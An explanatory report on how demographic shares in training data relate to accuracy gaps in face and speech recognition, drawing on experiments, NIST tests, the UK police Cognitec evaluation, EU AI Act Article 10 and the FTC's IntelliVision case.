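Even when the training set stays the same size, changing the mix of groups also changes which people are in it. Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024), in *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, avoided this by studying facial hair. They selected 5,000 men who each had 12 clean-shaven photographs and 12 with facial hair, and trained on 12 of each man's 24, so they could vary the share with facial hair from 0% to 100% without changing the men. Every set also had the same 60,000 photographs of women, and the researchers repeated each training five times.

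The researchers tested the networks on men in MORPH. After training with no photographs of men with facial hair, the networks still matched African-American men more accurately when both photographs showed facial hair (d-prime 5.75) than when both were clean-shaven (5.17). The standard deviation across runs was less than 0.1. For Caucasian men, the two values were almost equal, at 5.36 and 5.35.

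Changing the share had a smaller effect. For African-American men with facial hair, d-prime was 6.00 after an even split and 5.91 after training only on photographs with facial hair. For clean-shaven pairs, it was between 5.12 and 5.18 at all three shares. The even split was slightly better for both kinds of pair, but it left a gap of about 0.8 between them.

Facial hair is not a demographic group, and much of what a network learns about a man's face applies whether or not he has a beard, so transfer between bearded and clean-shaven faces should be unusually strong. Even so, Ozturk and colleagues provide the best-controlled case of a group scoring higher with no share of the training data, and they show that balancing the shares does not necessarily remove a gap.

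### Equalising scores by lowering the higher ones

A training mix can make groups' scores more equal without raising any group's score. The table compares three such mixes with the balanced set from the same study, giving the changes in percentage points.

| Training set | Gap between best and worst group | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gwilliam and colleagues: 25% African, 75% Asian | 9.0 → 1.9 | −0.2 | −1.6 | −8.6 | −4.8 |
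| Gong and colleagues: no White people | 1.4 → 1.1 | −2.5 | −2.6 | −3.6 | −1.6 |
| Neto and colleagues: half the people, balanced by typicality | 3.3 → 1.3 | −2.4 | −2.0 | −4.7 | −3.1 |

The mix in the top row had the lowest variance of all 89 mixes, 0.6, which made it the fairest on that measure. But every group scored lower than with the equal mix, and the score for Caucasian faces fell by almost nine points.

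The result from Neto and colleagues partly reflects the loss of half the training data. Compared with a random half of the original set, balancing by typicality left average accuracy unchanged but raised the scores for Africans and Asians by about a point each and lowered the score for Caucasians by 1.8.

The gap between women and men narrowed in a similar way. In Cherepanova and colleagues' test, it nearly closed when women made up about 90% of the people in the training data. Men's accuracy was 2 to 6 points lower than with equal numbers of women and men, depending on the network, while women's changed by less than one point. Albiero and colleagues' most accurate combination had its smallest gap when women made up 75% of the training data. For Caucasians in MORPH, most of the narrowing between 50% and 75% women came from lower scores for men.

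Scores can also become more equal without such losses. In Gwilliam and colleagues' mix with 60% Africans, variance was 9.5 instead of 13.5, and no group scored lower than with the equal mix. The framing problem makes it doubtful that this mix would do the same for cropped photographs, but the example shows why a measure of equality should be reported with each group's score.

### How far a share has to move to change the order

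In Neto and colleagues' balanced set, Caucasian faces scored 3.3 points higher than African faces, and halving the number of Caucasians lowered their score by 1.1 points. If each further halving lowered it by the same amount, about three halvings would eliminate the lead, leaving roughly 900 Caucasians. Results from the other studies are roughly consistent with this estimate. White faces were still recognised most accurately in Gong and colleagues' test with 1,000 White people in the training set, and Caucasian faces were recognised least accurately in Kolla and Savadamuthu's test with none.

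Asian and African faces started only 0.8 points apart, so halving the Asian share of the training data once was enough to reverse their order. Training share can therefore change the ranking when two groups start with similar scores or when one group has almost no training data. Across most other shares, a group's score rises or falls a little with its share, often by less than the existing gap between it and the next group.

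Whether a group has "almost no training data" may depend more on the number of people than on the percentage. Indians made up only 2.6% of MS1MV3, but that is about 2,400 people, more than twice the number of White people that was enough to keep White faces the most accurately recognised.

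## When does a small share lower accuracy?

Some large accuracy gaps also support the usual assumption. In 2019, most of the face-matching algorithms that NIST tested had far more false matches among Africans and East Asians than among Eastern Europeans. In 2020, five commercial speech recognisers made almost twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers. These gaps are much bigger than most of the reversals, and chance can't explain them. However, the developers did not disclose their training data, so the link to training share is uncertain.

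### Algorithms from Western and East Asian developers

Researchers who can't see the training data sometimes use the developer's country as a substitute, assuming that developers train mostly on faces from their own region. Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011), in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, did this with thirteen algorithms from a 2006 US government test. They combined the scores of eight algorithms from France, Germany and the United States into one Western algorithm, and the scores of five from China, Japan and Korea into one East Asian algorithm.

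At the low false match rates that most security systems need, the Western algorithm was more accurate on Caucasian faces and the East Asian algorithm was more accurate on East Asian faces. Both algorithms compared the same photographs, so if one group's photographs had been harder, both should have done worse on that group. The opposite results are therefore better evidence about the algorithms than one algorithm's results would be.

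In a smaller test, with 40 pairs from each group and closer matching on age and sex, both algorithms did better on Caucasian faces, the Western one by a much larger margin. This test measured the area under the whole ROC curve (AUC) instead of accuracy at low false match rates, which may explain the different result. Its estimates are also imprecise, because an AUC of 0.8 from 20 genuine and 20 impostor pairs has a standard error of about 0.07. The first test had over 200,000 East Asian impostor pairs, but at a false match rate of 0.01%, only about 20 would score above the threshold.

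The East Asian algorithms may not have been trained mostly on East Asian faces. Phillips and colleagues thought all the developers had probably used photographs from an earlier US programme, whose data was 70% Caucasian and 22% East Asian. If the East Asian developers added few photographs of their own, their result would be another case in which a group that made up a minority of the training data was recognised more accurately.

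### False matches in NIST's 2019 tests

Grother and colleagues made the comparison on a far larger scale, using one threshold for everyone. They ran 126 algorithms on about 880,000 good portraits of people born in 24 countries, taken from immigration applications. False match rates were usually highest among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest among Eastern Europeans. East African rates were often about 100 times the Eastern European ones, a difference the researchers compared to replacing a four-digit PIN with a two-digit one.

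Some algorithms developed in China did not follow this pattern. The table compares the false match rates of one of them, Yitu-003, with those of Imperial-002, which Grother and colleagues used to illustrate the usual pattern. The rates are for comparisons between men aged 35 to 50 who were born in the same country.

| Country of birth | Imperial-002 | Yitu-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 0.0034% | 0.0032% |
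| Ghana | 0.062% | 0.019% |
| Nigeria | 0.047% | 0.011% |
| Thailand | 0.072% | 0.0081% |
| Vietnam | 0.15% | 0.011% |

Among Chinese men, Yitu-003's rate was 0.0030%, slightly below the rate for Polish men. In an unusually specific disclosure, Yitu said in 2017 that its training data included about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals. Together, these figures fit the expectation that more data from a group reduces errors on that group.

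But Yitu-003 also had fewer false matches among West Africans. Its false match rate for Ghanaian men was about 6 times its rate for Polish men, compared with 18 times for Imperial-002. A billion Chinese photographs do not obviously explain this. Yitu may also have had many African faces, or learning to distinguish so many Chinese people may have helped with other groups. Any such benefit was uneven, since the rate for Somali men was 0.25%, nearly 80 times the Polish rate.

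The developer's country was an unreliable guide to which faces an algorithm recognised accurately. Grother and colleagues name seven Chinese developers, including Megvii, Dahua and Hikvision, whose algorithms had much lower false match rates on East Asian faces than usual. They also name three, Alphaface, Deepglint and SenseTime, whose algorithms had the usual high rates. Elsewhere their report lists Alphaface among the developers with low rates, so this division is rough. Algorithms from developers in India and Bangladesh had no similar advantage on South Asian faces, although there were only a few of these developers.

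A company may do its research or collect its photographs abroad, so its home country is only weak evidence about its data. A Chinese company might also test several networks on its customers' faces and sell the one with the fewest false matches. That would favour East Asian faces without changing their share of the training data. The researchers did not try to explain the differences.

High false match rates among East Asians are not inevitable, since some algorithms for searching databases, including one from the French company Idemia, had no detectable differences in false matches between groups. A search algorithm can use the other faces in the database to adjust its scores, which a one-to-one algorithm can't do. A developer may therefore be able to close the gap without changing the training data.

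In US mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates. Imperial-002 falsely matched American Indian women at 68 times the rate for white men, and American Indian men at 47 times that rate. American Indians probably supply very few training photographs, so this fits the usual assumption that a small share lowers accuracy. Correct matches would look false if the database listed some people under two identities, but the researchers discounted this explanation because fingerprints supported the identities. They did not know what caused the high rates.

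### Why a small share might raise false matches

According to NIST's results page, false match rates differ when an algorithm gives one group's pairs higher or lower similarity scores than another's. NIST says this "can occur due to under-representation of a demographic" in the training data.

This is plausible, because training teaches the network to tell apart only the people in the training set. If very few of them come from a particular group, training does little to teach the network what distinguishes that group's members, and it may give two strangers from the group a high similarity score. The networks that Kolla and Savadamuthu trained on single groups fit this explanation, since each was best at telling apart two strangers from the group it was trained on.

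A network that places a whole group's faces close together should also give higher scores to two photographs of the same person. A small training share could therefore raise a group's false matches and lower its missed matches. Black faces in US mugshots had this combination. If a small share caused it, the network missed fewer matches in this group because it was poor at telling the group's members apart. This is conjecture, since the training shares are unknown and ageing may also have affected the missed matches.

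According to NIST's page, anatomical similarity is the main reason for false matches in general. Training share could still have an effect, because a network with more examples may learn to use finer differences between faces. But some people, such as identical twins, would still be hard to tell apart no matter how many similar faces the training set contained.

The current results table, last updated in March 2025, compares false match rates in East Africa, East Asia and South Asia with those in Eastern Europe. For region $r$, the ratio is

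$$R_r=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\mathrm{FMR}_{r,i}}{\mathrm{FMR}_{\text{E. Europe},i}}\right)^{1/10}$$

where $i$ runs over the ten combinations of five age groups and two sexes. A ratio of 1 means parity on average, but it can hide differences that cancel out. If East Asian women of every age had four times as many false matches as Eastern European women, and East Asian men had a quarter as many as Eastern European men, the ratio would still be 1.

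The 2019 figures for Vietnamese and Polish men in the table above give ratios of 44 for Imperial-002 and 3.4 for Yitu-003. These ratios cover only one sex and age group in two countries, so they are not equivalent to the current regional ratios. Differences between groups persisted in NIST's September 2026 results, as Singal reported.

### Black and white speakers in five commercial systems

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. They selected 2,141 short clips from each group, matched on clip length and the speaker's age and sex. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest error rates, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%.

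A group's average WER doesn't show how many of its clips the systems transcribed very badly. The WER averaged over the five systems was above 50% for 23% of the Black speakers' clips, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

The study calculates its margins of error as if the clips were independent, although each speaker supplied many of them. If each speaker counted once, and speakers' average error rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the gap would be about 3 points. A gap of 16 points would still be far too large to be due to chance.

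### How the researchers separated sound from vocabulary

Speech recognisers of that time usually combined an acoustic model, which links sounds to words, with a language model, which estimates which words are likely to follow one another. Either could have caused the gap. Koenecke and colleagues first checked whether Black speakers used words missing from the systems' vocabularies. They listed every word that each system had produced in any transcript and checked how much of the speakers' speech the list covered. Google's list covered 98.7% of the words spoken by Black speakers and 98.6% of those spoken by white speakers, so missing vocabulary could not explain the gap.

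The companies' language models were not public, so the researchers used three public ones. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words a model has at each point. Lower perplexity means the text is easier to predict. With GPT-2, perplexity was 45 for Black speakers' words and 55 for white speakers' words, partly because the Black speakers used fewer different words.

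Some grammar of African American English was harder for the models to predict. The perplexity of "he a pastor" was 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". Such phrases were too rare to make the Black speakers' transcripts harder to predict overall.

Finally, the researchers found 206 phrases of five to eight words that both a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same sex and similar age had said. Across the five systems, the WER on these phrases averaged 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. Because the words were identical, differences in sound, such as pronunciation and rhythm, must have been enough to produce a large gap.

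The ratio between the groups was about the same as in the full test, but the gap was 10 percentage points instead of 16. Identical phrases also leave out most grammar that only one group uses, so this test shows that sound matters but doesn't rule out an effect of grammar. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) cites research in which habitual "be", as in "she be working", raised error rates.

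Koenecke and colleagues thought the likely cause was too little training audio from Black speakers. They had not measured how much of any system's training audio came from these speakers, and Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* describes Koenecke's explanation as speculation.

### Dialect, region and recording quality

All the white speakers came from California and all the Black speakers from the eastern United States, so regional accents could have contributed to the gap. The recordings also differed, because researchers recorded the interviews in Princeville, North Carolina, on cassette in 2004 and the others digitally between 2014 and 2017. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) attributes the disparity to differences in recording quality as well as dialect.

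Old cassettes can't explain all of the difference in accuracy. Researchers recorded Black speakers digitally in Washington and Rochester, New York, in 2016, but the median word error rate was 31% in Washington and only 20% in Rochester, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. A linguist counted features of African American English in a sample of clips and found 8.8 per hundred words in Washington and 4.7 in Rochester. The comparison is rough because there were only 13 speakers from Rochester, but it suggests that how people speak affects accuracy more than which racial group they belong to.

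A later study, *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025), compared speakers from the same region. It used recordings from Washington State in which everyone read words from a list, each placed in the same short sentence. The study tested four commercial systems in 2022.

| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
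| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% |
| Caucasian American | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% |
| ChicanX | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% |
| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% |

The average WER was 20% for African Americans and 15% for Caucasian Americans, a smaller gap than in the 2020 study, and IBM's system showed no gap. Region and vocabulary can't explain the remaining gap, but each group had only four speakers. A single speaker with an error rate 20 points higher than everyone else's would raise a group's average by 5 points.

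Newer systems still have this problem. In the 2026 comparison of nine recognisers described earlier, Black speakers had the highest WER on every one. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who spoke English as a second language. For each set, it measured the gap in WER between a standard accent and the accent with the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets.

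Choosing the worst accent in each set makes the gaps larger than they would be for a typical accent. With sixteen systems, a correlation between release date and gap has to be about 0.5 or stronger to be significant, so slow progress might not show up as significant. Still, even in one of the two sets that had improved, the most recent system had a gap of about 9 points, no smaller than the average over the whole period.

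Two studies changed the training data, which gives more direct evidence that share matters. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) used software to find recordings of African American English and trained a recogniser further on them. The word error rate for African American English fell by 7.7% in relative terms, and the gap with mainstream American English fell by 38.9%. If the error rate for mainstream speech stayed the same, these figures imply that the rate for African American English was about 25% higher than the mainstream rate before the further training.

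Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) found that further training on Black speech reduced but did not eliminate the gap between Black and white tutors. The errors also affected software that rated tutoring quality. Black tutors scored higher than white tutors on human transcripts, but this advantage disappeared when the software used automatic ones.

### The conditions under which share matters most

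In Rolf and colleagues' formula, the part of a group's error that depends on its own number of examples, $n_g$, is $s_g n_g^{-p_g}$. This part is large when the group has almost no examples, or when $s_g$ is large because examples from other groups help little. Suppose $s_g$ is 1 and $p_g$ is 0.5. Raising the group's share from 1% to 10% then lowers its error by 6.8 points in a training set of 10,000 examples, but by only 0.2 points in a training set of 10 million.

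The evidence that a small share lowers accuracy is strongest for shares near zero. In the face-matching experiments, leaving a group out of the training data lowered accuracy on that group far more than halving its data did. Even so, a 1% share that is too little in a small collection may be enough in a huge one.

Good evidence also supports the idea that share matters more when a group differs a lot from the majority. In Kolla and Savadamuthu's test, African faces seemed to resemble the other groups least, and accuracy on them fell the most when they were left out of the training data. The results from Washington and Rochester also fit this idea, although speakers in the two cities may have differed in other ways. Speech researchers can measure resemblance directly by counting dialect features instead of relying on a racial label.

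Share may also matter more when the whole training set is small, but this is less certain. The formula predicts it, and Fan and colleagues' results for expression recognition fit it, though their small and large collections also differed in many other ways. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* tested two versions of a Kaldi recogniser on African American English and found that the one with more training data had a WER of 55.3%, compared with 56.4% for the other. Whisper's smallest English model had a much lower WER, 28.5%, which the paper attributes to larger and more diverse training data. More data may help a group very little if almost all of it comes from people outside the group.

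False match rates are strongly associated with region, and the proposed mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence that training share causes the gap. Most experiments on training share measured accuracy with separate thresholds, which hides the kind of shift in scores that NIST describes. A direct test would vary one group's share and count false matches at a single threshold, using enough impostor pairs to measure rates as low as 1 in 10,000.

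## What should developers, auditors and lawmakers infer?

A balanced training set does not necessarily make a system fair. In all four experiments that included equal numbers of people from four racial groups, scores were still highest for Caucasian faces. The measures used can also hide differences between groups in false matches at a shared threshold.

An under-represented group's high score also doesn't mean that representation is irrelevant or that the system is unbiased. A group can score highest and still improve a lot with more data of its own. It can also have the fewest missed matches but an elevated rate of false matches, as Black people did in NIST's mugshot tests.

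### A defence of the best algorithms

In 2020, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, responded to NIST's 2019 results with *The Critics Were Wrong*, which argues that critics had judged face recognition by its worst algorithms. NIST tests whatever developers submit, and some entries missed up to 99% of genuine pairs. ITIF looked instead at 17 of the most accurate one-to-one algorithms. At a shared threshold, these algorithms missed at most 0.49% of genuine pairs for Black women and at most 0.85% for white men.

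ITIF was right that algorithms differ enormously, that buyers can choose among them, and that NIST found no detectable differences in false matches for some search algorithms. But the comparison of Black women with white men counts only missed matches, and Black people in mugshots already did well on that measure.

ITIF's figures for false matches are less reassuring. With thresholds that gave white men a false match rate of 0.01%, more than half of the 17 algorithms had rates of 0.03% or less for Black men, Asian men and white women. A threefold difference therefore counts as a good result, and the comparison leaves out Black and Asian women. Imperial-002, one of the 17, falsely matched American Indian women at 68 times the rate for white men, so an algorithm can rank among the most accurate overall and still have very unequal false match rates.

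ITIF replied to this kind of objection by pointing to absolute rates. One algorithm falsely matched American Indian women 13 times as often as white men, but still in barely more than one in 10,000 comparisons. Whether that rate is low depends on how many comparisons the operator makes. If a camera compared each passer-by with 1,000 people from the same group, about 9.5% of American Indian women would trigger a false match, compared with 0.8% of white men.

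The same problem affects ITIF's estimate for San Diego, where police made about 25,000 searches in 2018. Assuming that half were for people not in the database, ITIF calculated that a good algorithm would produce 13 false positives. ITIF applied one error rate to everyone. If a fifth of the people not in the database came from a group with an error rate ten times that of the rest, about nine of the 13 false positives would come from searches for members of that group.

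ITIF advised developers to diversify their data and did not argue that training share is irrelevant. In a note, it took the low false match rates of Chinese algorithms on Chinese faces as a sign that more minority faces in training may reduce bias.

### Checking a reported reversal

An auditor who hears that an under-represented group scored highest can begin with checks that need only the published results. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a report by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, shows how these checks work. It describes a test of the Cognitec software that police use to search custody photographs. The test used photographs of 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 custody images divided equally by sex and among Asian, Black and White people.

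In the table, a hit means the search returned the right person among the top two candidates, with a score above the threshold. A false positive means a search for someone who wasn't in the database returned at least one candidate above the threshold.

| Threshold | Hits: Asian | Black | White | False positives: Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
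| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |

At a threshold of 0.90, Asian people had by far the most hits, although they make up only 9.3% of the population of England and Wales. If they were also a minority in Cognitec's training data, this result is a reversal.

The easiest check is to look at how many people each group had and how uncertain its score is. There were 98 Asian and 168 White people. From the laboratory's standard errors, the 95% confidence intervals for hits at 0.90 are roughly 96.7–99.1% and 89.3–93.3%. These don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. In the RAF-DB expression test, the African-American interval would contain the whole Caucasian one, so an auditor could stop there, with no clear reversal to explain. The calculation should allow for several photographs of the same person.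 The laboratory's standard error for all hits is about one and a half times what it would be if every search were independent.

Auditors should next report both error rates, misses and false positives, at the threshold the operator uses. At 0.90, Asian people had more hits than White people, and nobody had a false positive. At 0.80, Asian people still had slightly more hits than White people, but about 100 times as many false positives. Black people had fewer hits than White people at 0.90 and more at 0.80, so an auditor who reported only hits at one threshold could have ranked either group higher, depending on the threshold. When a group does better on one error and worse on the other, the auditor should report a trade-off.

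The ratio of 100 is much less certain than the existence of a gap. The standard error of the White rate is as large as the rate itself, as it would be if all the White false positives came from searches for one person. If only one White person's search produced false positives, the true White rate could plausibly be five times higher, which would make the ratio about 20.

The auditor should then check the mix of categories within each group, by comparing plain accuracy with mean class-wise accuracy for expressions, and by comparing people of the same sex and age for faces. If the lead disappears, the mix produced it. In the British test, giving women and men equal weight barely changes the hit rates at 0.90, which remain about 98% for Asian people and 91% for White people.

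Age needs more care as an explanation, because the false positive rate at 0.80 was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over. The laboratory does not give ages by ethnic group, but age alone can't explain the low false positive rate for White people. About 100 of the 401 people were 42 or over. Even if all of them were White, at least 40% of the White people were younger. If only age mattered, the rate for White people would be at least 0.9%.

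Checking the photographs or recordings takes more work, because the auditor needs the files. The laboratory's test used the same cameras for every group, so different equipment can't explain its results, though lighting and backgrounds varied. If a group is recognised more accurately in one setting but not in another, as happened with NIST's mugshots and border photographs, the auditor shouldn't expect the advantage to hold for a new camera.

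The next step is to ask how the training share was counted. A group may make up a minority of the people but a majority of the images, in which case whether there is a reversal depends on which is counted. A training set can also contain edited copies, which add images without adding people. If the developer keeps the training data secret, as is usual with commercial systems, an auditor can report which group was recognised more accurately but can't say whether this contradicts the ranking claim.

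Retraining with altered shares is the most expensive check, and the only one that can show how a group's share of the training data affects accuracy. It requires a fixed test set and several runs of each mix, since scores can vary by half a point or more between runs. If the group keeps its lead at equal shares and also improves with more of its own data, then adding data helps the group, but differences in share don't explain its lead. If its score hardly changes, transfer from other groups or high accuracy even with little data probably matters more than share over the range tested. If the order flips, the training mix caused the change, although an auditor should still check whether the added photographs differed in quality.

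### Equal shares or extra data where it helps most

A developer who can fund one more round of data collection could aim for equal shares from each group or collect more from particular groups. Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern (2023) simulated this choice in *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition*. They trained networks on people from one racial group, then added people from the same group or another. They used three datasets and three kinds of network, and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

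Adding people from the group with the lowest initial AUC always raised that group's AUC more than adding people from any other group did. Adding people from the highest-scoring group widened the gap, even when that group had been absent from training, so including a missing group does not always make a system more equal. However, no addition lowered any group's AUC.

The best source of new data also depended on the dataset. In VMER, a version of VGGFace2 with race labels, each group gained most from its own data. In BUPT-Balancedface, adding African or Caucasian faces improved recognition of Asian and Indian faces more than adding Asian or Indian faces did. Gwilliam and colleagues had found a similar pattern, perhaps because of how their photographs framed the faces. Hong and colleagues, who built on the same code, still found the pattern when they controlled for how much of each picture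 the face filled. Face size is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though differences in alignment or lighting could still be responsible.

The lowest-scoring group doesn't always gain the most from each added example. In the invented example from the section on error floors, group A has 90,000 examples and an error of 3.65%, and group B has 10,000 examples and an error of 2.32%. Adding 10,000 examples from A lowers A's error by 0.03 points and B's by 0.01. Adding 10,000 from B lowers B's error by 0.31 points and A's by 0.01. A has the higher error but gains little because most of its error comes from its floor. Even if only 10% of users belong to B, adding B's data lowers the average user's error more than adding A's (0.044 points against 0.030).

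A developer in this position should collect B's data and look for another way to help A, such as better cameras. Nobody knows the curves in advance, but the developer could add a small batch from each group in turn, retrain several times and measure the change in both error rates at the planned threshold. In Neto and colleagues' experiment, the two rules would have led to the same choice, since African faces had the lowest scores and also the largest drop when their group was halved.

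Equal shares need no such estimates, which proved very unreliable when Rolf and colleagues based them on small samples. A developer who can't run a reliable pilot may do better with an equal split than with a precise target based on poor estimates. Equal shares become wasteful when some groups have stopped gaining from their own data. Hong and colleagues found that adding a group's own data helped it more than adding another group's, but this advantage shrank as the starting set grew.

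Hong and colleagues warn that collecting faces can also violate people's privacy and consent, and can expose marginalised groups to unfair monitoring when face recognition is used for surveillance. A company that photographs thousands of people from a small minority may therefore improve accuracy for that minority and also make its members easier to track. Getting consent is possible but takes effort. The 401 people in the British test agreed to let their photographs be used to evaluate police systems, but the laboratory mentions no such agreement for the roughly 116,000 people whose custody images filled the database.

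### Why a high score is not a reason to stop

A group's high average accuracy can hide a subgroup with a high error rate. In the British test, at a match threshold of 0.80, the National Physical Laboratory found false positives in 0.4% of searches for Black men and 9.9% of searches for Black women. Black women also had more hits than White women or White men, so an auditor who looked only at hits would have had no reason to investigate. A developer who collected more photographs of Black people without checking the balance of women and men could still miss Black women.

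Accuracy scores also apply only to the conditions tested. A system may recognise a group accurately in studio-quality photographs but poorly in dim video, and a developer without varied test images of that group will discover this late. Representative test data is at least as important here as representative training data, because adding training photographs doesn't show which conditions still cause errors.

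Legitimacy is a separate reason, because people who have to use a system, or whom the police use it to search for, have a reasonable interest in whether its makers considered them. That interest doesn't give a developer a right to their photographs. Members of a group may prefer that a developer test the system on a few consenting people, or that nobody use it on the group, and high accuracy for the group satisfies neither preference.

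### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act directly regulates the data used to train, validate and test systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the current text, the data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used, and reflect the place and setting of its use.

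The article sets no percentages and does not require equal shares. The meaning of "sufficiently" representative is open to interpretation. A dataset with equal numbers from four groups might not qualify if the system will mostly serve a fifth group. A dataset that exactly mirrors the population might also not qualify if it includes too few people from a small group for the system to learn from.

Article 10 also requires providers to examine the data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Providers must also identify gaps in the data and work out how to fill them. The article does not set a maximum difference in error rates between groups.

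None of these requirements is binding yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed their start. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. For high-risk AI covered by existing EU product laws, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

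The same amendment added Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. It allows providers of high-risk systems to process data that EU law specially protects, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Providers need to know people's ethnicity to measure error rates for each ethnic group. The article replaces a similar exception in Article 10 and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the makers and users of other AI.

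An organisation may use the sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, is inadequate for the task. It must secure the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The ban on sharing the labelled data could make independent checks harder, because an auditor would have to work inside the organisation or build a separate test set.

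### Police searches in Britain

Britain, which is outside the EU, took a different approach to its police database. A Home Office minister told Parliament that the department had commissioned the Cognitec test so that forces could check whether they were meeting their equality duty (Jones, *Police*, 2025). The duty requires public bodies to have "due regard" to equality (Home Office, *Summary*, 2025), but does not set an acceptable gap between groups. Police search some 19 million custody images about 25,000 times a month.

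The test found a problem by measuring only results, without any information about training data. It also showed who would be harmed by the errors. A false match may make someone in the database a suspect, but it does not harm the person in the crime-scene photograph. The National Physical Laboratory calculated how often each group would be the top false candidate if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as people arrested. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of those candidates, although they make up about 1% of the arrests used in the calculation. White men would be 29%, compared with 69% of arrests.

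Those figures come from a database with groups of equal size. If the real database contains far more White men, each search has more chances to match them falsely. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, so false positives should be more common at any given threshold.

The findings led to action, but only after a delay and a reversal. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias had been known for over a year. The threshold had been changed to correct it, but police forces complained that this produced fewer potential suspects and had the change overturned. The police lead for the database, whom DESIblitz quotes, defended the return to the original setting as the best way to protect the public and said training and guidance would guard against the bias. The data protection regulator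 learned of the problem only days before its December 2025 statement, ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), which called this disappointing.

Police were also using version 5.5 of the software when 5.9 was available. The vendor told Biometric Update that later upgrades had greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has since bought an algorithm from Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of its test states that the algorithm has accurate settings with "no significant demographic variation".

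That phrase is weaker than it sounds, because the laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, and a small test is less likely to find significant differences. With the Cognitec software at a threshold of 0.85, Black women had false positives in 1.2% of searches and White people in none, but the laboratory judged the variation in false positives too small to be significant. With only 60 Black women, the test could easily miss a real difference of that size. The same caution applies to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, which found no significant differences at two of three thresholds. A better rule would set the largest acceptable gap and require a test big enough to rule out anything larger.

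### IntelliVision's claims about its data

IntelliVision, a Californian company, sold face recognition for home security systems. Its website made the first of the two mistaken inferences when it promised "zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". The Federal Trade Commission alleged that both parts of this claim were deceptive (*In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*). The company had trained on images of about 100,000 people and used software to create variants of them. It had no tests to support the claim of zero bias, and NIST's public results showed that its error rates differed by sex and region of birth.

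A training set of about 100,000 people is not small, since MS1MV3 has only about 91,000. Even if IntelliVision had trained on millions of faces, it would still have needed test evidence for its claim of zero bias.

The case didn't settle what "bias" means. One of the five commissioners wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) that unequal error rates are not necessarily the best definition. But IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, so the company had to support every meaning a reasonable customer might take from it, including equal rates of false positives and false negatives.

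The settlement became final in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025). IntelliVision may no longer make claims about accuracy or lack of bias without competent and reliable testing, and the FTC can seek up to $51,744 for each violation. The order does not require the company to reduce any gap in accuracy between groups. If a competitor had the same error rates but never mentioned bias, it would not have made the same false claim.

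### Rules about data and rules about results

A rule about data composition can take effect before anyone is wrongly matched. It is most useful when a group is nearly absent from the data, because that is when its share matters most. A minimum number of people from each group would fit the evidence better than a minimum percentage. But above that minimum, composition poorly predicts who will be misidentified. An inspector who had approved Cognitec's training data would still not have known that, at one threshold, Black women had 25 times as many false positives as Black men.

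Rules about measured results address the harm itself, whether it comes from training, lighting or the operator's settings. They also let outsiders check a system whose developer keeps its data secret, as NIST's tests did with IntelliVision. Their weakness is that a result applies only to a particular test and threshold. British police could undo a correction by changing one setting, without changing the software or training data.

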